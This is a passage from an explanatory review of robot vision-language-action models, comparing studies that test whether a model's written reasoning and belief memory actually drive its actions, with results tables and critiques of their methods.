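Suppose a robot has to put away two similar blocks, and the first disappears from view once it is in the box. A model that looks only at the current image may not know that it has already moved one. Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel (2026), in *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models*, gave their robot a memory of 256 numbers, which they call its belief, and update it at every step:

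$$b_t = \text{GRU}(b_{t-1}, [e_t, z_t])$$

Here $b_{t-1}$ is the previous belief, and $e_t$ summarises the last few images, actions and sensor readings given that belief. The random variable $z_t$ lets the model represent several possible futures, and GRU is a standard network for updating a memory. The model learns by predicting what it will observe next, without belief labels. A VLM encodes the instruction as a goal vector once, at the start, and a separate controller uses this vector and the belief.

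Bagaria and colleagues tested the parts on a simulated two-object task in which objects became hidden, with 40 episodes per version:

| Version | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Controller without the belief | 32.5% |
| With a basic belief | 57.5% |
| With the random variable added | 62.5% |
| With image summaries trained to track the robot's motion | 77.5% |

The belief clearly helped, but the version without it also had no long-term memory, much like MindClaw without its table. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the robot needs to remember hidden objects, but weak evidence about the best format for that memory. A fairer comparison would be with a system that keeps a written note, such as "first block is in the box". Adding the random variable gained only two episodes, which could easily be chance. On a physical arm, the full system succeeded in 17 of 25 trials, with no other system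 for comparison.

This belief describes the physical state of the scene, so it corresponds to MindClaw's `visual_facts`, not its `actor_beliefs`. A vector could in principle also record where the man thinks his mug is, but this training would not teach it to do so. Fixing the goal at the start reduces delay to less than a fifth of OpenVLA's. However, if the person said "never mind" and nothing prompted the system to consult the VLM again, it would keep pursuing the old goal.

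### Changing what the robot has written

*Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements. Measuring how often the two disagree is useful, but agreement doesn't show that the plan caused the movement, since both could come from the same image. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the plan's text and see whether the movement changes.

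Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short description of the scene and its next move before each run of ten motor commands. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes with different text:

| Text the model received before acting | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Claims about what it is holding reversed | 87% |
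| Object names changed | 87% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences from 86% was statistically significant. The text had some effect, because editing it changed the gripper command in 19% to 27% of the affected runs, but the movements didn't follow the edited text.

Without any edits, the gripper moved as the text described in only 9.0% of the cases where the text mentioned grasping or releasing. It moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. This measure probably overstates the mismatch. A robot that writes "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still moving toward the bowl may need several more runs of commands before it closes the gripper, and each of those runs counts as a failure to follow the text.

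In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from the same model. They used LIBERO Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, and replaced object names in the instruction, the model's text or both. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

| Instruction | Text the model received before acting | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
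| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with the wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Its own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Text it had written for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the text. The correct text recovered almost 48 points and improved performance on all ten tasks, so the text can determine the action. Trinh and colleagues had expected only 5 to 15 points to remain unrecovered, but 38 did. The wrong instruction usually named something that wasn't in the scene, which may also have made it easier for the text to override the instruction.

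The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Lian and colleagues' image-only model almost always failed on the LIBERO Goal suite, because the scene doesn't reveal the goal. On the other three LIBERO suites, wrong object names in the text lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points. If Karnik and colleagues' 100 episodes came evenly from all four suites, the expected loss would be about 8 points, not far outside the range consistent with their data (a loss of 5 to a gain of 7). The text seems to matter when it contains something the model can't easily get from the image or the instruction. In Trinh and colleagues' repair test, the text contained the only correct statement of the goal. In normal use it doesn't, because the model writes the text from the same instruction it acts on.

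Correcting a model's reasoning therefore does not guarantee better behaviour. Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to steer DeepThinkVLA's word choices towards accurate statements. As judged by a VLM, the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's claims about what it was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success over 1,509 episodes stayed at about 78%. With the new text, 68 episodes that had failed now succeeded, while 77 that had succeeded now failed.

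The same method did help Alpamayo 1.5, a model that drives a simulated car. In one scene, the model was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but planned to drive on because the light for going straight was green. When given text about the arrow, it slowed down. On the 300 hardest of 888 driving clips, better reasoning cut collisions from 46 to 32.

That result needs some caution because the researchers chose the hard clips for the original model's bad driving on them, which favours almost any second attempt. On the other 588 clips, collisions rose from 98 to 104. However, a rival method that picked the best of four written explanations had no fewer collisions on the hard clips than the original model, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

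Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared earlier models in the Alpamayo family before and after reinforcement learning. In 200 driving scenes, the predicted path often improved even when an annotator judged the written reasoning to be unchanged or worse. This evidence is weak because there was only one annotator and some subgroups were small. Also, nobody edited the reasoning to test whether the path depended on it. Still, the results show why a better score after training on reasoning doesn't establish that the reasoning improved.

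### When the action is right and the reasoning is wrong

The model in *MindPower* can misread the start of a scene and still find the object and bring it to the person. The paper presents this as a strength of the reasoning chain.

But if the model describes the first half of the video wrongly and still goes to the fridge, its plan can't have depended on that description being right. This is evidence against the whole chain being the cause of the action. The sentence about the apple's location might have caused the plan, or the model might have taken the location directly from the video when it wrote the action.

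Foutter and colleagues argue formally that written steps will be consistent with one another if each produces the next, but that this consistency doesn't prove the action came from the steps. MindPower's consistency score therefore can't show where the action came from either.

Two edits to the apple scene would be more informative:

- Change the robot's own belief from "the apple is in the fridge" to "the apple is in the cupboard". If the text matters, the plan should go to the cupboard.
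- Change its belief about Alice from "she thinks it is on the table" to "she knows it is in the fridge". If her mental state matters, the robot should have less reason to step in.

If the first edit changes a model's actions and the second does not, the model is tracking the apple but not Alice. MindPower's model writes its actions as text straight after the chain, so the edits may well affect it more than they affect a VLA that outputs motor commands. Nobody has published this test.

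### What the writing costs, and what a reader gets for it

ECoT generates about 350 tokens per step, compared with seven for OpenVLA, and makes 1 to 1.2 decisions per second, roughly a third as many as models that don't write out their reasoning. Keeping the plan and subtask fixed for five steps made it 24% faster. Its success rate was 72% with them fixed and 63% when it constantly rewrote them. The 25 trials are too few to establish a difference, but keeping the plan fixed for a few steps didn't visibly reduce success.

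How much the delay matters depends on the decision. A robot can't spend a second on each motor command while handing a phone to a moving hand, but it usually can when deciding whether to tell a man about his mug. Written reasoning needn't be long either, since MindClaw used fewer tokens than the models that chose actions directly. Replacing some of MindPower's text with an internal representation, as its researchers hope to do, would make the chain less useful to the people around the robot.

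People can check and correct reasoning that is written out. If the robot writes "she thinks the apple is on the table", Alice can tell it that she knows where the apple is. Zawalski and colleagues tested this kind of correction on ECoT's hardest tasks. A person could interrupt once per trial with a remark such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit. Success rose from 32% to 80%. OpenVLA received the same kind of help through its instruction but benefited less.

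That benefit exists only where the text affects the action. With DeepThinkVLA, a person could correct a false statement about what the gripper is holding and see no improvement. Worse, a supervisor who reads a correct belief may assume that the robot will act on it.

A designer can ensure that the plan depends on the stated belief or goal by giving the planner that statement without the evidence behind it. But the planner then cannot detect errors in the statement, as happened in FISER when a guessed subgoal replaced the record of the woman's actions.
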